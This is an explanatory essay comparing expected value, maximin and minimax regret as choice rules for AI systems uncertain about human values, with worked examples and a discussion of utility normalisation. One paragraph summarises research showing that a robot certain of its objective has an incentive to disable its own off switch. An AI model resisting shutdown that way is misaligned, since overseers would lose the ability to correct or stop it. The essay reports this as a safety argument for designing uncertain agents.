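# Expected value, maximin and minimax regret as decision rules for AI systems uncertain about human values

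## What are the three rules, and when do they disagree?

Decision theory studies how to choose with incomplete information. Usually the missing information is a fact, such as whether a drug works. An AI system acting on someone's behalf may instead know quite well what each option would bring about, but not how much the person would value the result. Such a system is a value-uncertain agent. It needs a rule for choosing an option when the possible valuations disagree, and statisticians and economists worked out the main rules well before AI researchers took them up. The expected value rule picks the option with the highest average value across the valuations. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one under each valuation, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

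Suppose someone asks an assistant to sort out a digital archive and then can't be reached. The assistant's menu has three options: leave the archive as it is (A), reorganise part of it (B) or reorganise all of it (C). Under H1, the person wants a tidy archive, and A, B and C are worth 0, 6 and 10. Under H2, the person relies on the old arrangement, and the same options are worth 0, −2 and −8. H1 and H2 are candidates, meaning value functions that an agent thinks may be the right one, and together they form the candidate set. The assistant also has a prior, which is the probability it gives each candidate before seeing further evidence. Here the prior is 0.8 for H1 and 0.2 for H2. The expected value rule picks C, maximin picks A and minimax regret picks B.

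### Why designers leave the objective open

It is hard to write down a single value function for the system to maximise, though doing so would be simpler. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people struggle to quantify exactly how strongly they prefer one thing to another, and that a full specification needs such a number for every situation and action. People also tend to confuse the value of a situation in itself with the value of the situations it leads to. The numbers also differ between users, so nobody can set them once for everyone.

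A written objective can also look fine and still be wrong about situations its author never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target while preferring dirt paths to grass. The robot works when she tests it on dirt and grass. Then it meets lava, which her objective never mentions, and drives straight in. The paper treats Alice's objective as only limited evidence of what she wanted. In a world without lava, an objective that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote, so her choice between them is no evidence of whether she wanted the robot to avoid lava. A robot that reasons this way ends up with a candidate set of objectives, some of which penalise lava.

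There is also a safety argument for keeping a robot uncertain about its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a robot certain of its objective has an incentive to disable its own off switch unless the human at the switch is perfectly rational, because the human might wrongly stop an action the robot is sure is good. An uncertain robot has a reason to leave the switch alone if it treats the human's decision as evidence, since a press means the action was probably bad. If it regards the press as a random event, it gains nothing by waiting for it.

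This line of work is called assistance games, in which a human and a machine share one value function that only the human knows. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate its principles: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. They also prove that when the human reasons imperfectly, a machine stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's values. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) builds on the same idea and adds that an assistant should stay uncertain about the person's present condition as well as their preferences.

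*The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges the assumption that people have a "true utility function" for assistance games to estimate. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no such function exists. The three rules deal with uncertainty about which function a person has, not whether the person has one. Each rule takes a set of candidate functions as its input, so its results depend on how carefully that set was chosen. Even if a true function exists, the method of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues can't do well, as they concede, unless the candidates include something close to it.

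### The formulas, worked through

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, sets the three rules side by side for a planner who does not know the true "state of nature". Put candidates in place of states and the formulas carry over unchanged. Write vᵢ(x) for the value of option x under candidate i, pᵢ for the prior on candidate i, and vᵢ* for the value of the best option on the menu under candidate i. Then the rules are:

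- Expected value: choose the x that maximises Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ(x).
- Maximin: choose the x that maximises minᵢ vᵢ(x).
- Minimax regret: choose the x that minimises maxᵢ [vᵢ* − vᵢ(x)].

The quantity in square brackets is the regret of x under candidate i, which is the gap between what the agent achieved and what it could have achieved if it had known that candidate i was correct.

| Option | Value under H1 | Value under H2 | Average (prior 0.8 on H1) | Worst case | Regret under H1 | Regret under H2 | Largest regret |
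|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave as is | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B: reorganise part | 6 | −2 | 4.4 | −2 | 4 | 2 | **4** |
| C: reorganise all | 10 | −8 | **6.4** | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The average for C is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−8) = 6.4, and the average for B is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−2) = 4.4. The choice of C depends on the prior. If p is the probability of H1, A always scores 0, B scores 8p − 2 and C scores 18p − 8. B overtakes A at p = 0.25, and C overtakes B at p = 0.6. So the expected value rule picks A when p is below 0.25, B when it is between 0.25 and 0.6, and C when it is above 0.6. An agent that puts p at 0.55 instead of 0.8 would pick B instead of C, so somebody has to be able to justify the prior.

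Maximin and minimax regret don't use the prior, so they give the same answer whether H1 is nearly certain or nearly ruled out. This is useful if the prior was a guess, but it means ignoring any good evidence the prior was based on.

Under maximin the agent compares 0, −2 and −8 and leaves the archive alone. All three figures come from H2, so the agent would make the same choice even if a full reorganisation were worth 1,000 to a person who wanted one. Minimax regret does take the values under H1 into account. If C were worth 20 under H1 instead of 10, the largest regrets would be 20 for A, 14 for B and 8 for C, and the agent would switch to C under minimax regret but still choose A under maximin.

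With the original numbers, the best achievable value is 10 under H1 and 0 under H2. A falls short of the best by 10 if H1 is right, C falls short by 8 if H2 is right, and B never falls short by more than 4. Regan and Boutilier describe this maximum shortfall as a guarantee that, whichever candidate is correct, no other choice would have beaten B by more than 4. They also describe the calculation as a game in which the agent moves first and an adversary then picks the candidate that makes the shortfall largest. The adversary picks H1 if the agent chose A and H2 if it chose C.

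People sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, and the two rules do coincide when the best available option is worth the same amount, M, under every candidate. The largest regret of x is then M minus the lowest value of x, so minimizing the largest regret is the same as maximizing the lowest value. When the best achievable value differs between candidates, as it does between H1 and H2, the two rules can lead to different choices.

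In Manski's medical version, a planner must give everyone one of two treatments and knows only a range for each treatment's success rate. Suppose the old treatment succeeds in 40 to 50 per cent of patients and the new one in 30 to 90 per cent. Under maximin, the planner compares the lowest possible success rates and keeps the old treatment. Under minimax regret, the planner compares how far each treatment could fall short of the other. The old treatment could fall short by 50 points (90 minus 40) and the new one by only 20 (50 minus 30), so the planner switches. With two options of this kind, Manski's condition amounts to picking the range with the higher midpoint.

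### Dominated options and mixed ones

Some choices are easy under any rule because one option dominates another, meaning it is worth at least as much under every candidate and more under at least one. For example, B dominates a fourth option, a careless partial reorganisation worth 5 under H1 and −3 under H2, so no agent has a reason to choose that option. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls respect for dominance a "close to universally accepted" requirement. None of A, B and C is dominated, so the archive case needs a further rule.

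The expected value rule never selects a dominated option as long as every candidate has some probability. Maximin and minimax regret can select one when options tie. Suppose the assistant could leave the archive in place but repair its broken links, for a value of 3 under H1 and 0 under H2. That option dominates A, but both have a worst case of 0, so they tie under maximin. The usual remedy is to remove dominated options first or to use dominance as a tie-breaker. A unique winner under either rule can't be dominated, because any option that dominated it would score at least as well.

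The agent may also choose at random, using a randomised policy that picks each option with a set probability. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage describes a library reader who flips a coin to choose between two detective stories. Randomising never raises the best expected value because, as Savage notes, a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. It doesn't help maximin in the archive case either, because no option is worth more than 0 under H2, and A is already worth 0 there.

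Randomising does help with regret. If the assistant chooses B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2, its average regret is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 under H1 and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 under H2. Its maximum regret is therefore 3.2, compared with 4 for B alone. No mixture does better. If H1 is weighted at 0.6 and H2 at 0.4, the weighted average regrets of A, B and C are 6, 3.2 and 3.2, so every mixture averages at least 3.2, and a mixture's larger regret can't be below its average. The expected value rule also switches from B to C when the prior probability of H1 is 0.6. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior.

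The mixture's worst-case average shortfall of 3.2 improves on 4 only if it is measured before the draw. After the draw, the archive is in the state that either B or C leaves it in, and C alone can fall short by 8. If an agent must settle on one option, minimax regret selects B.

A planner responsible for many people can hedge in a similar way without leaving anyone's outcome to a single draw. In Manski's medical case, a planner using minimax regret would give five in seven patients the new treatment and the rest the old one, while a planner using maximin would still give everyone the old one.

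### Policies, and what averaging throws away

Reorganising an archive takes many steps, and what the assistant does at one step affects what it can do at the next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (which files sit where), a set of actions (move, rename, merge, stop), and, for every state and action, a probability of arriving in each possible next state. A reward function, r, assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor below 1 often makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a plan for what to do in every state the assistant may meet, and A, B and C are three of a huge number of possible policies.

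For a given policy, let f(s, a) be the discounted total probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a. Regan and Boutilier call these numbers visitation frequencies. The policy's value under a reward function r is r · f, the sum of r(s, a) f(s, a) over all states and actions. The three rules then apply as before, except that each candidate is now a reward function and each option is a policy. A policy's regret under a reward function is the value of the best policy under that function minus the policy's own value, with both values taken over the whole run.

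This form makes it easy to see an odd property of the expected value rule. Averaging the value of a policy over the candidates gives

Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ · f) = (Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ) · f.

The right-hand side is the value of the same policy under a single reward function, the mean of the candidates. The two sides are equal because the visitation frequencies don't depend on which candidate is correct. So an agent that maximises expected value over a set of reward functions behaves exactly like an agent whose only reward function is their average. In the archive case, it acts as if it were certain that A, B and C were worth 0, 4.4 and 6.4.

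The expected value rule doesn't account for how much a plan's value varies between candidates, so it ranks a plan that might badly hurt the person equal to one that can't if their averages match. Suppose C, the full reorganisation, were worth 7 under H1 and 4 under H2, instead of 10 and −8. Its average would still be 6.4, so the expected value rule would rank it the same as before. But C would now dominate both other options, and maximin and minimax regret would both switch to it.

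This equivalence is in tension with the reasons for leaving the objective open. In their lava experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues inferred a distribution over reward functions, but planning for the average would have ignored the uncertainty, so they planned for the worst case instead. The equivalence holds only if the agent can't learn more about the reward function, as they explain in the off-switch paper. Once the agent can ask a question or watch someone reach for the switch, its later actions can depend on which candidate reward function is correct. The visitation frequencies then differ between candidates, so the expected value no longer factors into a single set of frequencies and the average reward.

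### Where the rules came from

Averaging is the oldest of the three rules, and Manski traces the recommendation to maximise expected utility to the 1700s. The worst-case rules came out of mid-twentieth-century statistics, particularly the work of Abraham Wald, who wanted a general theory of how to act on data without first assigning probabilities to the unknowns. A biographical account hosted by the University of St Andrews places the principle of minimising the maximum risk in Wald's first paper on the decision problem, and records a disagreement over how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. The link is clear by *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949), which opens with theorems on two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, from which it proves that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions. Wald counted losses where the archive table counts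 values, so his "minimise the largest loss" is maximin with the sign reversed.

Savage proposed measuring loss in each state from the best result possible in that state, which gives minimax regret. He disliked the word "regret" because he found it emotionally charged. He at first thought the idea was Wald's, because in the problems Wald treated as typical, the best achievable result was zero in every state, so minimax regret and Wald's rule agree. German-language textbooks often also name the rule after the economist Niehans, for his 1948 article on price formation under uncertain expectations, *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen*.

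Savage preferred minimax regret to maximin because maximin can leave useful evidence unused. In his example, a man about to climb a ladder wonders whether it is defective. He loses 1 unit if he buys a new ladder. If he uses the old one, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin he should buy a new ladder however many tests the old one passes, because any plan that might put him on a defective ladder has a worst case below −1. Suppose a test gives the wrong result one time in ten, whether the ladder is sound or defective. If he follows the test, his average regret is 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound. If he buys a new ladder regardless, his regret is 2 if the old one was sound. Minimax regret therefore favors following the test over always buying a new ladder, while under maximin the test makes no difference. Savage called that absurd, and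 Manski finds the same defect when maximin is used to choose between treatments with data from a clinical trial.

Savage's support for minimax rules did not last. In the preface to the later edition of his book, he listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics of his day and recommended personal probabilities instead.

Wald and Savage dealt with uncertainty about facts. They used a single scale of gains for all states, so a loss of 9 on a broken ladder and a loss of 2 on a needless purchase were amounts of the same thing. Rival value functions don't necessarily share a scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a person's preferences fix a utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, much as temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The 10 under H1 and the −8 under H2 may therefore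 have no common unit.

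## Does it matter where each candidate's zero and unit are set?

The standard method of assigning numbers to a utility function, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses preferences between gambles and leaves the zero and the unit arbitrary. If H1 is right, the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. B therefore has a value of 6 on a scale where A is 0 and C is 10. Values of 9, 15 and 19 for A, B and C would represent the same preferences, and so would 0, 60 and 100. In general, a·v + b represents the same preferences as a value function v, for any positive a and any b. The average of a·v + b over a gamble is a times the average of v, plus b, so all gambles keep their order.

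With one value function this freedom does no harm. A value-uncertain agent, however, sets numbers from different functions side by side, and its choice may depend on which version of each function it happens to hold. In the archive case, four versions of H2 that all describe the same preferences lead to these choices:

| Change to H2 | H2 values of A, B, C | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
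|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, −2, −8 | C | A | B |
| Add 9 | 9, 7, 1 | C | B | B |
| Add 20 | 20, 18, 12 | C | C | B |
| Multiply by 10 | 0, −20, −80 | B | A | A |

### Moving the zero

Suppose we add a constant cᵢ to every value under each candidate i. The expected value of option x becomes Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ(x) + Σᵢ pᵢ cᵢ. The second sum is the same for every option, so the ranking by expected value doesn't change. The regret of x under candidate i becomes (vᵢ* + cᵢ) − (vᵢ(x) + cᵢ), and the constant cancels. Under maximin the agent compares minᵢ [vᵢ(x) + cᵢ]. The constants don't cancel here, so they can change which candidate gives the worst case and how the options rank.

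If we add 9 to the H2 values, the worst cases of A, B and C are 0, 6 and 1, so maximin picks B. If we add 20 instead, they are 0, 6 and 10, all from H1, and maximin picks C. Adding a constant doesn't change the person's preferences, but the agent picks A if the constant is below 2, B if it is between 2 and 14, and C if it is above 14.

Minimax regret is a form of maximin. Minimising the largest value of vᵢ* − vᵢ(x) is the same as maximising the smallest value of vᵢ(x) − vᵢ*, so minimax regret is maximin with each candidate's zero set at its best achievable value. In the archive case, this subtracts 10 from every H1 value and nothing from the H2 values. The worst cases are then −10, −4 and −8, so B wins. The two rules differ only in where each candidate's zero is set, so anyone who prefers plain maximin needs a reason for the zeros they started with.

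### Choosing a reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when they planned for the worst case in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their candidates are lists of weights on features of the robot's path, such as how much grass it crosses, and the reward is the weighted sum. Whoever encodes the features chooses what counts as zero, usually arbitrarily. Moving a feature's zero adds a different constant to each candidate's reward, since each candidate weights the features differently.

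Their appendix shows how much this matters with an example of two actions. Shifting the features so that the second action has the value zero under every candidate makes its worst case zero. The first action can beat that only if its value is positive under every candidate, which means that every candidate prefers it. If even one candidate disagrees, the agent takes the second action. If the shift instead gives the first action the value zero under every candidate, the agent takes the first action when the candidates disagree.

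The same argument works when there are more options. In the archive case, no option beats another under both candidates, so maximin picks whichever option is set to zero under both. With B at zero, the values are −6, 0 and 4 under H1 and 2, 0 and −6 under H2, so maximin picks B, whose worst case is 0. With C at zero, it picks C. Maximin therefore needs a reference point, an outcome set to zero under every candidate, and the choice of reference point can determine the decision by itself.

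Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose three ways of setting the zero. One gives the initial state the value zero under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. Another sets the zero at the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, so the robot falls back on that behaviour. In the archive case, an assistant that had only ever done partial reorganisations would fall back on B.

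The third compares a path with all the other paths the robot could take. From each candidate's reward for a path ξ, they subtract

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(rᵢ(ξ)) dξ.

This is a soft maximum. It adds up all the possible paths but gives by far the most weight to those with the highest rewards, so it is usually close to the best achievable reward. Applied to the three archive options, with a sum in place of the integral, it gives 10.02 for H1 and 0.13 for H2, compared with true maxima of 10 and 0. The worst cases become about −10.0, −4.0 and −8.1, so the agent picks B, as it does under minimax regret. The two rules can choose differently when a candidate has many nearly optimal paths, because they all add to the total. The training reference did best in the paper's Lavaland comparison, though the authors expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

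The same difficulty arises with language models. Developers often train a reward model, which scores a language model's responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers response 2 to response 1 as 1/(1 + e^−(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the responses' rewards. The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, even with unlimited data, the method recovers the true reward only up to an additive constant. The unknown constant is harmless for a single reward model. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which fits such scores to the work of software agents, re-centres them after each fitting step.

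The choice of zero matters to anyone who combines several reward models by taking their minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that each model can add a different constant to its rewards for every prompt, which makes the minimum and the median across models meaningless. They add a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair. This pulls the two rewards towards opposite sides of zero, so each model's zero ends up near the midpoint of the responses that raters compared. That midpoint is a reference point much like the training features in *Inverse Reward Design*. Models trained on absolute ratings, such as a toxicity score for each response, don't have this problem.

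### Changing the unit

Moving the zero affects only maximin, while changing the unit can affect all three rules. If every H2 value is multiplied by 10, the averages of A, B and C become 0, 0.8 and −8, so the expected value rule switches from C to B. The largest regrets become 10, 20 and 80, so minimax regret switches from B to A. Maximin still chooses A, but only because A has the value zero under both candidates and no other option is better under both. Adding 9 to the H2 values first would have made the same multiplication switch maximin from B to C.

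For the expected value rule, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, show that the unit and the prior do the same job. Their note came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on how an AI should act when it is unsure what people would want on reflection. To follow the argument, write each candidate as vᵢ(x) = mᵢ + sᵢ nᵢ(x), where mᵢ is its lowest value, sᵢ is its range (highest minus lowest) and nᵢ runs from 0 to 1. Then

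Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ nᵢ(x) + Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢ.

The last sum doesn't depend on x, so it can't affect the choice. Dividing the rest by the total Σⱼ pⱼ sⱼ doesn't affect it either. The agent therefore acts as if it were averaging the rescaled candidates nᵢ with the weights

Lᵢ = pᵢ sᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ sⱼ.

Fallenstein and Stiennon call Lᵢ the loudness of candidate i. The ranges in the archive case are 10 and 8, so the loudness of H1 is 8/(8 + 1.6), or about 0.83. Multiplying the other candidate's values by 10 lowers it to 8/(8 + 16), or one third. An agent that kept the original values but lowered its prior on H1 from 0.8 to 2/7 would also give H1 a loudness of one third, and would make the same choices as the agent with the multiplied values. Nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it thought H1 was improbable or thought the stakes under H1 were small.

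Loudness depends on the method used to rescale the candidates, so it doesn't express a belief, even though the weights add up to 1 as probabilities do. Evidence still changes it in the usual way, so an observation that doubles the odds of H1 against H2 also doubles the ratio of their loudness, provided the units stay fixed. Rescaling doesn't change the agent's beliefs about facts, given that a particular candidate is right.

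Fallenstein and Stiennon accept that people have sensible intuitions about probabilities, which is a reason to keep probability separate from strength of preference. But they doubt that people have comparable intuitions about how strong one set of preferences is relative to another, especially when a machine is trying to learn someone else's preferences. The person's choices among gambles could not show that they would care twice as much if H2 were right as if H1 were right. Since the units are somewhat arbitrary, so are the weights, and Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest treating the choice of loudness as the real task.

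The unit in a Bradley-Terry model measures how consistently people choose between responses. A difference of 1 means that a rater picks the higher-scoring response about 73 per cent of the time. Someone who cares a great deal but clicks carelessly will produce small differences, so reward models trained on different people can share this unit without measuring strength of preference on the same scale.

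Units matter more under minimax regret than under a rule with a prior. The regret under candidate i is sᵢ times the regret measured on the rescaled version nᵢ, so the ranges are the only weights in the calculation. A designer who adopts minimax regret to avoid defending a prior therefore still has to justify the units. If the H2 values are multiplied by some factor, the rule picks C when the factor is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 5, and A when it is above 5.

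### Putting candidates on a common scale

Moral philosophers face the same problem when they are unsure which ethical theory is right. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. The policy is wrong according to average utilitarianism but required by total utilitarianism. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord ask whether adopting the policy is more wrong under average utilitarianism than rejecting it is under total utilitarianism. There is no obvious way to begin answering. Some philosophers conclude that such comparisons are never, or almost never, possible.

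Choosing a scale because it looks natural can let one theory determine the decision. For example, average and total utilitarianism could be scaled to agree about worlds with a single inhabitant. In a world of billions, far more is then at stake according to total utilitarianism, so its recommendations determine nearly every choice. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that this effect is systematic. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value increasingly favours the recommendations of total utilitarianism, or of related views that count only wellbeing above some critical level, even for someone who thinks these views improbable.

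MacAskill and his co-authors look for a scale that gives equally probable theories "equal say". One proposal, from the philosopher Ted Lockhart, is range normalisation, which sets the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 under every theory. In the archive case, A, B and C become 0, 0.6 and 1 under H1 and 1, 0.75 and 0 under H2. Multiplying H2 by 10 before normalising makes no difference. Maximin and minimax regret also become equivalent, because the best achievable value is 1 under both candidates. Both rules pick B. Under the expected value rule, the agent prefers C to B when the prior on H1 is above about 0.65, up from 0.6 before normalisation.

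The paper's counterexample to range normalisation involves Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. After range normalisation, lying is a full unit worse than not lying under the absolutist theory. If the family has four members and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving them is worth about four parts in twenty billion under utilitarianism. So Sophie mustn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million.

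Range normalisation fails here because it uses only each theory's highest and lowest values. Variance normalisation uses the values of all the options and divides them by their standard deviation within each theory, a measure of how far they typically lie from their mean. The absolutist theory gives nearly every option one of two widely separated values, so its standard deviation is large for its range and its values shrink compared with range normalisation. The utilitarian theory gives most everyday options similar values, so its values are stretched. The archive example has no such contrast. The standard deviations there are about 4.11 and 3.40, and the agent switches to C at a prior of 0.645, almost the same as before.

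The paper offers two formal arguments for variance normalisation. The first defines a theory's "say" as its distance from a theory that values all options equally. On the ordinary straight-line measure, that distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal variance. But if distance means the largest single gap, the same argument supports range normalisation, and the paper admits that the straight-line measure isn't obviously right. The second argument, based on voting power, considers how much a tiny increase in a theory's credence would improve the outcome by that theory's own standard. Only variance normalisation makes that improvement the same for every theory. If voting power is instead just the chance that the increase changes the decision, the argument supports a method that equalises the average gap between pairs of options.

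MacAskill and his co-authors acknowledge an objection to equal say itself. People owe fairness to each other, not to theories, which can't be wronged, and perhaps some theories simply have higher stakes. The objection seems especially pressing for an assistant with one user. If someone knows that losing the old arrangement would be ten times as bad for that user as the H2 numbers imply, normalising removes that information. Equal say is easier to defend when nobody has such knowledge and the agent needs some scale in order to act.

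### Which options set the scale?

Each of these methods measures the range or the variance over some set of options. "Narrow" methods use only the options currently available. They are easy to apply, but their choices between pairs of options can form a cycle. Suppose one theory has credence 0.4 and ranks three options Z, Y, X from best to worst. Two others have credence 0.3 each and rank them X, Z, Y and Y, X, Z. When only two options are available, every narrow method gives each theory the same gap between them, so the option with more credence behind it wins. Y beats X with 0.7, Z beats Y with 0.7, and X beats Z with 0.6.

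MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer "broad" methods, which use all the decisions the agent might ever face. Under these methods, a choice about lying can matter a great deal to a Kantian and hardly at all to a utilitarian. But an agent can rarely tell where its current options lie in such an enormous set. MacAskill and his coauthors reply that they are describing what makes a choice right and that finding a usable procedure is a separate question, but an AI designer has to answer both.

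*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) presents a version for agents that learn by trial and error. It divides each theory's long-run values by their typical spread across the situations the agent meets, then averages the results, weighted by credence. Ecoffet and Lehman tested it on small simulated trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. The agent diverted the trolley more readily as X grew.

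Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action that was terrible on both theories. Although neither theory would ever choose it, its presence made the agent leave the trolley alone in many cases where it had previously diverted it. In their example, diverting is worth −1 on both theories, doing nothing is worth −X to a utilitarian and 0 to a deontologist (who judges acts by rules), and doomsday is worth −300 and −10 respectively. For a single decision with X = 5 and no doomsday action, variance normalisation favours diverting whenever the credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent. Adding doomsday raises the standard deviations to about 140 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology. Dividing by them shrinks the utilitarian gap of 4 between diverting and doing nothing to almost zero, so diverting now needs a credence of about 89 per cent. Range normalisation gives nearly the same figure.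 Removing dominated options solves this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to extend that to more complicated ones.

They also tried to avoid a common scale by giving each theory a fixed budget of votes to be spent on actions. The doomsday action did not affect this system, but the system had other faults. In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, no matter how many people were on the track. The agent also never took a compromise action that was second best on both theories.

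*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) avoids the need for a unit by ranking the theories. Any difference on a higher-ranked theory overrides every difference on a lower one. This suits a designer who regards some duties as absolute, but the lower theory affects the choice only when the higher one rates the options equally, and theories of equal rank need another method to decide between them.

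### Armstrong's proposals, and the problem of timing

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked on normalisation with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, came to a less settled view. In *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017), he describes a case where the right answer seems clear. Suppose two candidates assign the same values to different options, for example 0, 6 and 10 for A, B and C under one and 10, 0 and 6 under the other. The agent can treat this as a single value function plus ordinary factual uncertainty about which option leads to which outcome, which averaging by the prior handles. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the way the argument pairs options with outcomes hid an assumption, and Armstrong replied that every pairing gives the same recommendation. The argument gives no reason to prefer normalising by range or by variance, because both methods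 treat two such candidates alike.

In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong compares five methods and finds that range normalisation, which he calls the dumbest, has the best formal properties. It doesn't change when a menu lists the same option twice, but variance normalisation does. For example, if the assistant had two equivalent ways of carrying out C, the prior at which it switches to C would fall from 0.645 to 0.632 under variance normalisation. Variance normalisation can also change when the agent distinguishes between situations that differ only in something no candidate cares about, such as the colour of the ink on a proposal. This worries Armstrong because it means the agent can't safely ignore irrelevant details.

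Range normalisation still bothers him, because it makes a candidate's weight depend on the worst thing the agent could do, which seems to invite extortion. He is more drawn to equalising the gap between the best policy and a random one. MacAskill and his co-authors reject that method because it treats a theory and its exact opposite differently.

One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving a dollar the same value under every candidate, so that far-fetched extremes wouldn't matter. The commenter then found that this can drive spending on a candidate to zero if it has diminishing returns to money. Spending less on such a candidate makes each further dollar more valuable by its standard. Equalising the value of a dollar then reduces the candidate's weight, so the agent spends even less on it.

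Armstrong's later proposal, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), replaces the random policy with a "random dictator", which picks a candidate at random according to the prior and maximises it. The method divides each candidate by the gap between its highest achievable value and its value under the random dictator. Adding duplicate options, or actions that are not best under any candidate, does not change the result.

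Its weakness, as Armstrong notes, is that it counts the prior twice. In the archive case, the random dictator picks C with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2. H1 falls short of its best only when A is picked, so its gap is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The gap for H2 is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. The more probable candidate has the smaller gap, so dividing by the gap increases its weight, and the prior then increases it again. If the two ranges were equal, the odds of 4 to 1 in favour of H1 would become 16 to 1. Armstrong considered some fixes, but they made the weights jump in some cases.

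The most serious objection is that these methods all depend on what the agent expects it could achieve, which changes as it learns, so the result depends on when the agent normalises. A commenter on the 2019 post gave the example of an agent that doesn't know how large the universe is. Suppose it thinks a small universe and one a million times larger are equally likely, and it scales total utilitarianism so that the expected stakes are 1. If it then learns that the universe is small, the stakes fall to about two millionths, and the theory loses nearly all its influence. If it had normalised after learning this, the theory would have kept its full weight.

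Armstrong's first answer was to normalise separately for each possible size of universe. But then total utilitarianism gets relatively less weight in large universes and more in small ones, which is hard to reconcile with what it values, and he left the question open. Repeating the calculation as time passes doesn't help. If one candidate's value depends mostly on what happens today and another's on the next ten years, by tomorrow the agent can do little to affect the first. Normalising again would scale that small remainder up to full size, and the agent would abandon a plan it had good reason to start.

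MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this drift by measuring the variance with the agent's fundamental prior (the probabilities it had before any evidence) and never updating the scale. This keeps the agent's choices consistent over time, but an AI system's designers have to decide what its fundamental prior was.

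## What happens when candidates are added, dropped or duplicated?

Even after the scales are set, an agent's choice depends on which candidate value functions its designers list. They might list one twice under different descriptions, or add one that almost nobody holds. The archive assistant considers only H1 and H2, and changing that list affects the three rules very differently.

### Counting the same candidate twice

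Suppose the designers have no prior and give every candidate the same weight. With one H1 and one H2, options A, B and C average 0, 2 and 1, so the expected value rule picks B. If someone enters H1 three times, in slightly different words, the averages become 0, 4 and 5.5 and the rule picks C. With one H1 and four copies of H2, the averages are 0, −0.4 and −4.4 and the rule picks A. The evidence about the person is the same in all three cases. Copies don't change the choice under maximin, which still picks A, or minimax regret, which still picks B, because a copy can't create a new worst case or a new largest shortfall.

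This problem comes from counting entries instead of judging how probable they are. An agent with a real prior avoids it by dividing its 0.8 probability for H1 among the copies of H1.

Decision theorists call equal weighting the Laplace rule, and the standard objection to it is that it is sensitive to copies. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that the objection proves too much. He shows that an agent without probabilities can't meet the demand that copies make no difference together with four other demands that look just as reasonable. He credits the demand about copies to the mathematician John Milnor, whose *Games Against Nature* (1951) was an early axiomatic study of such rules.

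His proof starts with two options and two candidates. Option x is worth 2 under the first candidate and 1 under the second, while y is worth 1 and 2. If the agent has no reason to think either candidate more probable, it should be indifferent between x and y. Suppose the second candidate is now listed twice, so that x is worth (2, 1, 1) and y is worth (1, 2, 2). If copies don't matter, the agent is still indifferent. Now suppose there is a third option, z, worth (2, 2, 1). Because z is y with the first and last values swapped, the agent should be indifferent between y and z, and therefore between x and z, even though z dominates x, being worth more under the second candidate and the same under the others.

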